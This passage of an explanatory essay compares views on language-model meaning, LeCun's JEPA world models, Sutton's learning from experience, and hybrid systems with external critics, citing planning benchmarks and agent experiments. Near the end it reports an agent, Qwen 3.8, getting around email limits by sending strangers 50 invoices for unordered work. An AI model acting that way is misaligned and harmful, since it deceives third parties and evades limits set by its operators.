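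On this view, a word's meaning comes mostly from its conceptual role, or how its concept connects with others such as payment and delivery. Text is good evidence about these connections because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the connections from text to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements. They treat reference as one aspect of meaning that some concepts have and others lack. The octopus would then have some parts of the meaning of "coconut" but not others, such as what a coconut looks like. Similarly, people meant something by "water" long before they knew its chemical composition.

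Coelho Mollo and Millière object that many different networks of concepts could be equally coherent, so something outside them has to determine which one fits our world. That seems right for "coconut" but less convincing for "and", which refers to nothing and plausibly gets its meaning just from its role in reasoning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even "and" is meaningless when a language model produces it, because the model lacks the intentions that meaning requires.

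### Words that refer through their history

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth, identical to ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have believed the same things about "water", so the word would have played the same role in their thinking. Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam explained that the word's history on each planet connected it to a different liquid.

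In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue against the premise that speakers need experience of a thing, or accurate beliefs about it, before their words can refer to it. They describe a student, Luke, whose only substantial belief about the mathematician Peano comes from a single sentence he read, which says that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he still says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would lack this connection, so they would not be referring to anyone.

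A language model's training text also has this kind of history, whether or not the model can detect it. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the important question is whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't. They leave that question open. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, and they warn against demanding more of a model than we demand of a small child.

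Mandelkern and Linzen end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things he has never encountered. But Izzy is a human being who presumably wants to get out, and we may credit his words with meaning partly for that reason. The comparison shows that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference, which is all Mandelkern and Linzen need, but it doesn't show that a language model is like Izzy in other respects.

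If they are right, reference is also very easy. Luke can't tell Peano from Gödel, and Putnam's typical English speaker refers to elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart. So showing that a model's words refer would tell us almost nothing about how much it knows.

### Grounding acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on text need not leave a model's internal states cut off from the world. The published version of their argument, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for a state to represent something. The first is that the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Smoke doesn't represent fire, however, so the second is that some process of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. For example, certain neurons in the visual system respond to edges,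 and evolution preserved them because they do. The second condition also explains how a representation can be wrong, since a neuron that fires when there is no edge has failed to perform its function.

Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog summary of their argument relies mainly on the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If this training rewards accurate answers, it preserves internal states that help the model get the facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about text prediction alone. Their best case for it is a network that learns to track the position on a game board because this helps it predict the next move.

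How well this works depends on who judges the answers. If the raters believe that lemmings jump off cliffs, training will favour internal states that track that belief rather than what lemmings do. The argument is stronger where a program checks the result, as with code. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog, also objected that engineers tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, so it isn't clear what sets a language model apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller represents a few things, because they don't claim that representing something amounts to understanding it.

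They also argue that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They imagine a network trained on complete recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. It would have far more information than a language model about how the world looks and moves, but it too would only be predicting recordings that others had made. If text is too indirect to ground a representation, so are these recordings, which differ from text in how much information they contain.

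### Why a domino never falls

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that even if a network acquires an accurate inner model of some part of the world, this wouldn't amount to human-level understanding. They reject the idea that having a world model is all there is to understanding, but they don't deny that AI systems could understand things.

One example comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. An operator sets out 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. Signals run through loops of dominoes that test whether 641 has any divisors other than 1 and itself, and if one turns up, a particular stretch of dominoes falls. That stretch never falls. With a model that tracks every domino, one can explain this by saying that none of the neighbouring dominoes fell, and explain each of those in the same way. The better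 explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't a fact about any domino.

The natural reply is to let the model's states include "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi respond that if a state can be anything at all, the claim that understanding consists of having a world model can never be proved wrong, because its defenders can always add whatever was missing. This is a fair objection to the general theory, but less so to a claim about a particular network, because we can test whether a network represents primality. If it does, it should be able to predict what happens with 643 dominoes without simulating them, and what a computer built from water pipes would do if it ran the same test. Mitchell's approach of asking which questions a model can answer handles the example fairly well, because success on "Which domino falls next?" is poor evidence of success on "Why does this one never fall?"

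### Facts, definitions and superintelligence

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about what the systems can do. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus couldn't find a coconut, but they disagree with Bender and Koller about whether its word "coconut" has no meaning or only an incomplete one. No experiment on the systems would settle that, or whether a model belongs to a community of speakers. Sometimes the two sides are discussing different things. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the standing meaning of a word from what a speaker intends by using it. Mandelkern and Linzen address whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller's relation M concerns what speakers intend, so a model's words could refer even if the model never meant anything by them.

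Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can measure whether a system trained only on text gives useful advice about bears, how closely the relations between its concepts match those between ours, and whether its errors become rarer with more text. Piantadosi and Hill regard it as an empirical question whether predicting text can teach a network conceptual roles. Bender and Koller's claim that a system without meaning will eventually be detected can also be tested.

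Superintelligence is defined by performance, so a system could be superintelligent without meaning in the strict sense. Its words would not have to refer to anything, and its statements would not have to express intentions of its own. If a machine designed better catapults than any engineer, they would still be better even if a philosopher proved that its word "rope" was meaningless.

Two of the abilities that Bender and Koller include in meaning are much harder to do without. A system that acts on physical things has to connect words with what its cameras show, and one that works for people has to work out what they intend from what they say. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn these abilities from data that goes beyond form, and that language models may be important components of a full solution. Their argument therefore counts against a superintelligence trained only on text,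 but not against one that includes a language model.

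## The case for learning from the senses and from action

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton are often quoted together as critics of language models, but they want different machines. LeCun's complaint is more practical than Bender and Koller's argument about what words mean. He thinks text leaves out most of what a machine would have to learn about the physical world. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks a model should learn from what happens when it acts rather than from what people have said.

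LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company says on its website that "real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world."

### A four-year-old's data

LeCun still relies on the comparison he used in his debate with Brown. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), reported his latest version on November 30, 2026. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which he says is almost all the text publicly available online, and each token takes about 3 bytes to store. His figures for a four-year-old's vision are the same as before:

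Text: 30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Yann LeCun compares the data a young child has taken in through the senses with the text used to train a large language model, and puts both at roughly 100 terabytes. The child will take in as much again in the next few years, while the supply of text is running out. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

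The figure for vision is rough. It assumes about a million fibres in each optic nerve, each carrying one byte per second. In early 2024 LeCun assumed ten bytes per second and a smaller body of text, and calculated that a four-year-old had seen 50 times as much data as the biggest language models. The two amounts are now almost equal in his estimates, but his conclusion hasn't changed, so it can't depend much on the number.

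Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes by this measure, more than twenty times the text of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and learns next to nothing. Each moment of vision is nearly the same as the one before, whereas writers tend to leave out what their readers can already predict. LeCun agrees that vision is highly redundant but sees this as an advantage, because a network learns by finding regularities, and pure noise has none. This is a good argument that video can teach a network, but the comparison in bytes is still misleading because a redundant terabyte contains less information than a dense one.

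Evidence from blind people also counts against the claim that thinking well requires 100 terabytes of visual data. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox as an infant, yet in 1711 he took the Cambridge chair of mathematics that Newton had held, and he lectured on optics. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, found that people blind from birth were less sure than sighted people what colour particular things are, but reasoned in much the same way about why things have the colours they do. These cases refute the claim that intelligence needs sight, but they leave open whether it needs some contact with the world. A blind child still hears, touches and moves around, while a network that only reads does none of these.

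### Why video is harder to predict than text

LeCun thinks that training a network to predict the next frame of a video, as a language model predicts the next token, will fail because the data are continuous and noisy. Such training is the obvious plan if there is more to learn from the senses.

Suppose a ball hits a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. A language model in a similar position gives each of two tokens a probability of 1/2. A network that has to output a single picture can't do that. Take a pixel on the left that will be 1 if the ball goes there and 0 if it doesn't. If the network outputs p and training penalises the squared error, the expected penalty is

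½(1 − p)² + ½p²

which is smallest at p = ½. The best picture therefore shows two half-transparent balls, an outcome that never happens.

Current video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future at random, but they still have to draw every detail of it, including details that nobody can predict and hardly any task requires. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of the exact positions of every blade of grass in a field and every leaf on a tree.

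### Predicting representations

LeCun's remedy, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The network turns each frame into a list of numbers, its representation, and predicts the next representation instead of the next picture. The simplest working version comes from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a group that includes LeCun. An encoder turns the observation o into a representation z, and a predictor takes that representation and an action a and estimates the next one:

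zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the representation of the frame that actually followed:

L_pred = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor, so if the blades of grass are unpredictable, the encoder can lower the loss by leaving them out.

Unfortunately, a JEPA's encoder can also leave out everything. If it outputs the same numbers for every frame, prediction becomes trivial and the loss falls to zero, even though the network has learned nothing about the world. Researchers call this collapse. It can happen because a JEPA partly sets its own targets, whereas a language model's targets are the tokens in the text, which the model can't change.

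Maes and colleagues prevent collapse with a second term:

L = L_pred + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here Z is a batch of representations, λ is a weight set to 0.1, and SIGReg measures how far the representations are from an even, bell-shaped cloud. It measures them along 1,024 random directions and checks whether the values in each direction form a bell curve. If all the representations are identical, they fall on a single point and fail every check.

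A robot can use a trained JEPA to plan its actions. The user supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into z_g, and the planner looks for the sequence of H actions that minimises ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. It tries many random sequences in the model, keeps the best few, generates new ones close to those, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action or two, takes another picture and plans again.

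This is a world model in the strict sense, except that it predicts a single state, without probabilities. If the task depends on which way the ball bounces, the encoder has to keep that information, and the predictor again averages the possible outcomes. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of the field, a version that predicts probabilities has so far worked only in theory and in toy experiments.

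Maes and colleagues also tested whether their network, which has just 15 million weights, had learned any physics. In three simulated environments, they measured its prediction error when an object suddenly jumped to another place or changed colour. The jump raised the error significantly in all three, but the colour change had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. Greater sensitivity to position than to colour suits a planner that has to push blocks around, but would be less suitable for a system that sorts fruit by ripeness.

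### What a million hours of video taught a robot

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025, is the best-known test of the idea on real robots. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder of up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict the representations of the hidden parts. This stage used no data about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely, together with records of the arm's movements. The data had no labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

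They ran the result on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. For comparison, they used Octo, a robot model that imitates demonstrations and had trained on over a million of them. Each task had ten trials per laboratory, and these are the averages:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
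| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Assran and colleagues also tested LeCun's claim about pixels by planning with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they had trained further on the same robot data. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, considered ten times as many candidate actions, and in the same laboratory succeeded with the cup 80% of the time and with the box 50%. This is decent evidence that predicting representations is more practical for planning than generating video. However, the group was comparing its own method with a generator that, as far as it knew, nobody had used to control a robot before.

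The researchers gave the robot a lot of help. For pick-and-place, they supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the system switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

LeCun's arithmetic also counts against his argument when applied to V-JEPA 2. The system trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it grasped a box one time in four. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised its average accuracy at recognising actions and objects by 1.0 point, while filtering unsuitable videos out of a large YouTube collection raised it by 1.4 points. If the quantity of visual data explained a child's advantage, V-JEPA 2 should have overtaken the child. The child must either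 learn in a better way or get better data, and one obvious difference is that a child chooses where to look and what to grab.

### What AMI Labs has published

AMI Labs has published little under its own name. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), which tracks the company's output, notes that most earlier papers by its researchers listed former employers such as Meta. It identifies one exception, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026), whose five authors, including LeCun, all list the company as their affiliation.

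Zhang and colleagues worked on planning far ahead, where small prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows rapidly. They stacked several JEPAs, each with its own representations and each predicting in longer steps than the one below. The top level makes a rough plan to reach the goal, and the states it predicts along the way become goals for the level beneath, down to the level that moves the joints. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the upper levels kept the robot's position but lost the details of its legs, which swing too fast to predict over long periods. A single-level model reached the goal in 18% of attempts, while a three-level model reached it in 73% and used less computation. However, the three-level version did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train it on.

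The plain method scored zero on videos of real robots, where the room, the lighting and the objects change from one recording to the next. The encoder kept the background, which was easiest to predict, and dropped the robot, so its representations were useless for planning. The SIGReg term didn't prevent this because the encoder had not collapsed to a constant. LeCun argues that a network should ignore what it can't predict, but in these videos what it could predict was irrelevant to the task. Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by adding a third term, which requires the network to work out from two successive representations what action the robot took between them. They scored the resulting plans by how closely these followed a human operator's movements, and haven't yet tried them on a physical robot.

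French Tech Journal also credits AMI Labs with RoboJEPA, another October 2026 system, but Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, list Meta and academic institutions in Montreal. They trained JEPA predictors of up to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, and found that the prediction error L falls with the amount of computation C according to

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

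where A, α and γ are fitted constants and E is the error that no amount of computation would remove. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion weights predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-weight models closely. Language models owe much of their funding to regularities like this one, because investors could see roughly what more computation would buy. Some of what it buys here arrives late. In a simulated task that required pushing an object to a target, no model succeeded at all until training had used about 10²² operations. The fitted value of E also suggests that the models are already close to the best they can do with the present data and training method.

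Given one photograph of the goal and no intermediate ones, the largest model used a real robot arm to grasp an object in 67% of trials, lift one in 50%, and pick one up and place it in 27%. Zholus and colleagues also tested π₀.₅, a robot model built on a language model and instructed in words, which succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53% of trials on the same tasks. They caution that the two models were trained differently and given their goals in different forms. The results don't clearly favour either approach, since π₀.₅ did far worse on the simpler tasks but succeeded about twice as often on the hardest one.

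Driving is one of LeCun's favourite examples. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). JEPAs haven't closed that gap either. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Choromanska (2026) tested existing JEPAs on driving and found that they were either accurate but slow to run or fast but not good enough to plan with. A new version ran a hundred times faster, but when given a picture of a point about 20 metres ahead, it finished 2.8 metres from that point on average, even with 8,192 candidate paths to choose from.

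### Learning from consequences

Sutton's objection would still apply to a network trained on all 100 terabytes of what a child sees, because the network would have learned without acting. V-JEPA 2 learned about robot arms from recordings of people steering them. It never changed in response to its own failed attempts.

David Silver and Sutton set out the alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can make a machine competent at many things but can't take it past what people already know. They also argue that most high-quality human data has been used or soon will be. They want agents that learn from one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations, act on the world through more than chat, and get their rewards from it. Such agents would plan by predicting the results of their actions, and wouldn't have to reason the way people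 do.

The source of the reward matters most. A person who rates a cake recipe after only reading it is rating the cake they expect. Silver and Sutton would accept ratings from people who have baked and eaten the cake, because those ratings reflect how it turned out. They would also accept exam results, a patient's heart rate or the measured strength of a new material. A system that learns only from expectations can't discover a recipe that looks wrong but tastes good. Silver and Sutton apply the same argument to reasoning. A machine trained on the thoughts of people from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thoughts of people from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. To get further, either machine would have had to make predictions, act on them and find out where they failed.

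In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton went further and denied that language models have a model of the world at all. He said they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Taken literally, this is wrong, since a language model can give a good answer when asked what will happen to a dropped glass. He supported the claim with a better argument, that a deployed model doesn't learn from events that contradict its predictions. He also said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal because it doesn't change anything. It doesn't during pretraining, since the next token in the training text stays the same whatever the network predicts.

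LeCun would not accept this programme either. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake in which learning by prediction is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. A reward provides a few bits of information after a series of actions, while each frame of video provides millions. But H-JEPA's failure on the robot videos is some evidence for Sutton's view. Most of the information in those videos was about the background, and the network represented the robot only when training forced it to take actions into account.

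### Language models that see and act

Both criticisms apply most strongly to a network trained only on text, and developers have long since added images and reinforcement learning to the training of their leading models. When a model writes a program that fails its tests, the failure is a consequence of the model's own action and doesn't depend on a human rater's opinion.

Patel made a version of this reply to Sutton, suggesting that a language model gives reinforcement learning a good place to start. The practical case for this is strong. A learner that writes programs by choosing 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing any particular program, so it will almost certainly never earn a reward to learn from. A pretrained model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts. Silver and Sutton's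 own leading example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, started from a pretrained language model. It learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated some 100 million more by trial and error. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge is always possible but in practice has always turned out badly, because researchers get locked into it. This is the thesis of his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, and Go illustrates it. AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games overnight. Nobody can run a hospital a million times to find out which policies kill patients, so a system that has to act there needs a great deal of knowledge before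 it starts. When Patel mentioned the Olympiad results, Sutton answered that mathematics consists of computing what follows from assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

LeCun makes nearly the same distinction. In Seoul he said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, and that most information about the real world is much less predictable. It seems at least as important that a computer can check answers in these two fields cheaply and within seconds. If that is the real reason models do well at them, reinforcement learning should spread to other fields as fast as developers can find quick, reliable tests for them, and more slowly to fields where the result of a decision takes years to appear.

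AMI Labs maintains that generative methods, which have been successful with language, "do not work well" on sensor data such as images, much of which is unpredictable. On this view, giving a language model pictures doesn't help much if it treats them as more tokens to predict. But a language model can use pictures without predicting them. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder, which had learned without text, to a language model and trained the pair to answer questions about videos. The combined model scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a benchmark about what happens in short clips, the best result at the time for a model of about 8 billion weights.

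Models that learn from the senses and from action also need language. V-JEPA 2, RoboJEPA and H-JEPA all take their goals as pictures, so a person who wants a cup moved has to photograph it where it should end up. A photograph can't express a condition such as "unless it's full", and none of the three models can ask what the person meant. Assran and colleagues name this as a limitation and, like Zhang and colleagues, suggest connecting the world model to language as the next step.

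## The case for the language model as one part of a larger system

A robot could combine a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, with a language model, which handles people's requests. Supporters of hybrid systems also want separate parts for planning, memory and checking. They regard language models as very good at language and as a huge store of rough knowledge, but they think it's a mistake to expect one network to do everything else as well.

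### Language and thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, for example that English allows "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional competence is using language to get things done, which also takes reasoning, world knowledge, tracking a situation and working out what other people mean. Models can have one without the other. Some, for example, recognised "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English but struggled to infer from it that if the syntax improves, so does the semantics.

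Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models were close to human level in formal competence, at least in English, but patchy in functional competence. Learning grammar did not require an enormous amount of text. A model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people. Their examples of functional failure are now dated and include GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition.

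The distinction between language and thought comes from research on the human brain. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes a network of brain areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that responds when a person reads, listens, speaks or writes. Brain scans show that this network is largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or consider what someone else believes. Some people who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about causes. Others with brain damage speak fluently but have difficulty solving problems.

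However, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) report in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* that people with more severe language loss tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that the brain areas for language and reasoning lie close together, so a large stroke may damage both. The few patients who lost language but kept their reasoning are therefore more informative than the average patient, because they show that an adult can reason without language. The language areas may still take part in some of this thinking, as *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* concludes for understanding events without words.

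None of this shows that a machine needs separate parts. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system organised differently inside could behave the same way, and that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence, because people put so much of their knowledge and reasoning into words. They also say that engineers can create a division of labour by building separate components, or that training can produce specialised parts inside a single network. The second kind of system would look like an ordinary language model from the outside, so the brain evidence doesn't favour hybrids over a single network.

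### Four ways to divide the work

*From Word Models to World Models* (2023), by Lionel Wong and colleagues, uses the language model only to translate sentences into a probabilistic program, which is code that describes an uncertain situation. A separate inference engine works out the answer. Suppose that the players in a tug-of-war contest have fixed strengths, that nothing is known about them in advance, and that the stronger player always wins. The language model turns "Ann beat Bo" into a line of code that rules out every case in which Bo is stronger. Three of the six possible rankings of Ann, Bo and Cy put Ann above Bo, and two of those three also put her above Cy, so the engine calculates a 2/3 chance that Ann would beat Cy, who hasn't played yet. If Bo had also beaten Dee, the chance would rise to 3/4. The language model never estimates a probability, but if it mistranslates a sentence,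 the engine will calculate correctly from a program that misdescribes the situation.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "AGI", argued in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that improving language models step by step was not a practical route to human-level AGI, though they could form significant parts of such a system. His design, OpenCog Hyperon, is built around a shared graph of concepts and the relations between them. Programs for logical inference, evolutionary search and pattern recognition read from and write to this graph. A language model can be one part of this system, supplying language and raw knowledge.

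The language model has a much larger role in CoALA, a scheme that Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues set out in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). The surrounding software keeps a working memory for the current task and long-term memories for past events, facts and skills. The model proposes actions, evaluates them and picks one. An action can affect the outside world, like sending an email, or only the system itself, like looking up an old note or saving a new one. Today's agents, with their notes and tools, fit this description well. CoALA also allows learning by changing the model's weights, which is much harder than saving a note.

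In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) let the language model propose any plan but leave approval to separate programs, called critics, which check each plan and send the problems they find back to the model. The model can also help write the critics, fill in details the user left out and convert plans into the format each critic needs.

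Outside critics were used because GPT-4 was bad at checking its own work. When it had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour, letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse. It failed to recognise its own correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

### One trip through the loop

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, built a version for planning trips. Suppose someone wants three days each in Lisbon, Vienna and Oslo, and has to be at a wedding in Oslo on day 2. There are flights between Lisbon and Vienna and between Vienna and Oslo, but none between Lisbon and Oslo.

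The model's first plan is to visit Lisbon, Oslo and Vienna, in that order. A format critic confirms that the software can read the plan, and three other critics then check it. The critic for lengths of stay finds no problem. The flight critic finds no flight from Lisbon to Oslo, and the event critic finds that the traveller will be in Lisbon on the day of the wedding. A controller combines the two problems into one message and sends it to the model, together with the original request and the rejected plan.

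Next the model generates Oslo, Lisbon, Vienna. This plan gets the traveller to the wedding but still requires the missing flight, so the flight critic rejects it. On the third attempt the model generates Oslo, Vienna, Lisbon, which every critic accepts, and the user sees this plan. If the model had failed ten times, the user would have received no plan.

The loop is sound, meaning that every plan it releases satisfies the critics, but it isn't complete, because the model may never generate a plan that works. With ten rounds, GPT-4o's success rate on these trip problems rose from 3% to 40%, so most requests still ended without a plan.

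### Planning as the test

Planning is a good test of the hybrid view because a program can check whether a plan works. A classical planning problem specifies a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. In Blocksworld, for example, the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, and it can't move a block that has another on top of it.

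PlanBench, a benchmark from Kambhampati's group, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35% of them. When the researchers changed the names of the objects and actions, GPT-4 solved only one. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models were probably retrieving partly memorized plans.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, then tested o1-preview, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In October 2024 they reported that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only 24% of 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 moves. When given 100 impossible problems, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced complete but invalid plans for 54.

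With an external checker, o1-preview's score on the larger Blocksworld problems rose from 24% to 98% within seven rounds. Seven independent attempts at each problem would have solved about 85% if the problems were equally hard, and fewer if they weren't, so the model probably benefited from the checker's comments as well as the extra tries. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, the score rose from 13% to 44%.

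Models have since become much better at planning on their own. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools. The results, which include a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, show how many tasks each system solved:

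| System | Ordinary names | Names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, and had 30 minutes for each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised puzzles such as Sokoban despite the random names, so earlier exposure to them may have helped it. But in the four domains it never recognised, it lost only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved with the original names.

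This refutes the claim that language models can't plan, at least for models also trained to reason by reinforcement learning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) still cites evidence that such models "cannot reliably plan", but the newest models in the evaluations it relies on are ones like o1.

The same results also support combining the two approaches. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks in Childsnack, which is about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 elevator tasks, while Gemini solved 36. A system that ran both and kept any valid plan would have solved at least 279 tasks, the sum of the better result in each domain, compared with 245 for Gemini alone. The classical planner typically finishes within seconds on one processor core, while the language models need clusters of expensive chips. But planners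 require tasks in formal notation, which is how all of these were supplied, so someone who can only describe a problem in English needs a language model or a human expert to translate it first.

### Running a business for three days

Someone running a business has no complete list of permitted actions and their effects. For *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Andon Labs had AI agents invent and run 15 real businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a browser and no human help.

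All 15 businesses lost money, though few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours either. Claude's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because its businesses lost only $89 on average, although they sold nothing. An agent that did nothing would have beaten every one of them, so the ranking is a poor measure of business ability.

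Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. No customer paid any of them. Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row. When Qwen 3.8 ran into limits on its outgoing email, it got around them by sending strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350 in total, for work they had not ordered. It considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate sales method. A simple critic that required an order for every invoice would have stopped all 50, but it would not have helped Qwen find customers.

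*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent running on Gemini opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April with a budget of $21,000. The agent arranged permits, suppliers and job advertisements competently, but by mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. It had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, which ran the experiment, suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the context window, leaving the agent with no record of them. That wouldn't explain the tomatoes, but if she is right, checking an ordinary stock list before every order would have prevented much of the waste.

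### Will the model absorb the other parts?

Anyone who adds a component is betting that the model won't soon learn to do the same job. In early 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues had good evidence that language models needed outside help with planning problems of five blocks, but within two years a model working alone was beating competition-winning planners on much harder ones. Their design may also help models learn to plan without it. They point out that plans which have passed the critics make good training data, and a model trained on them will need the critics less often.

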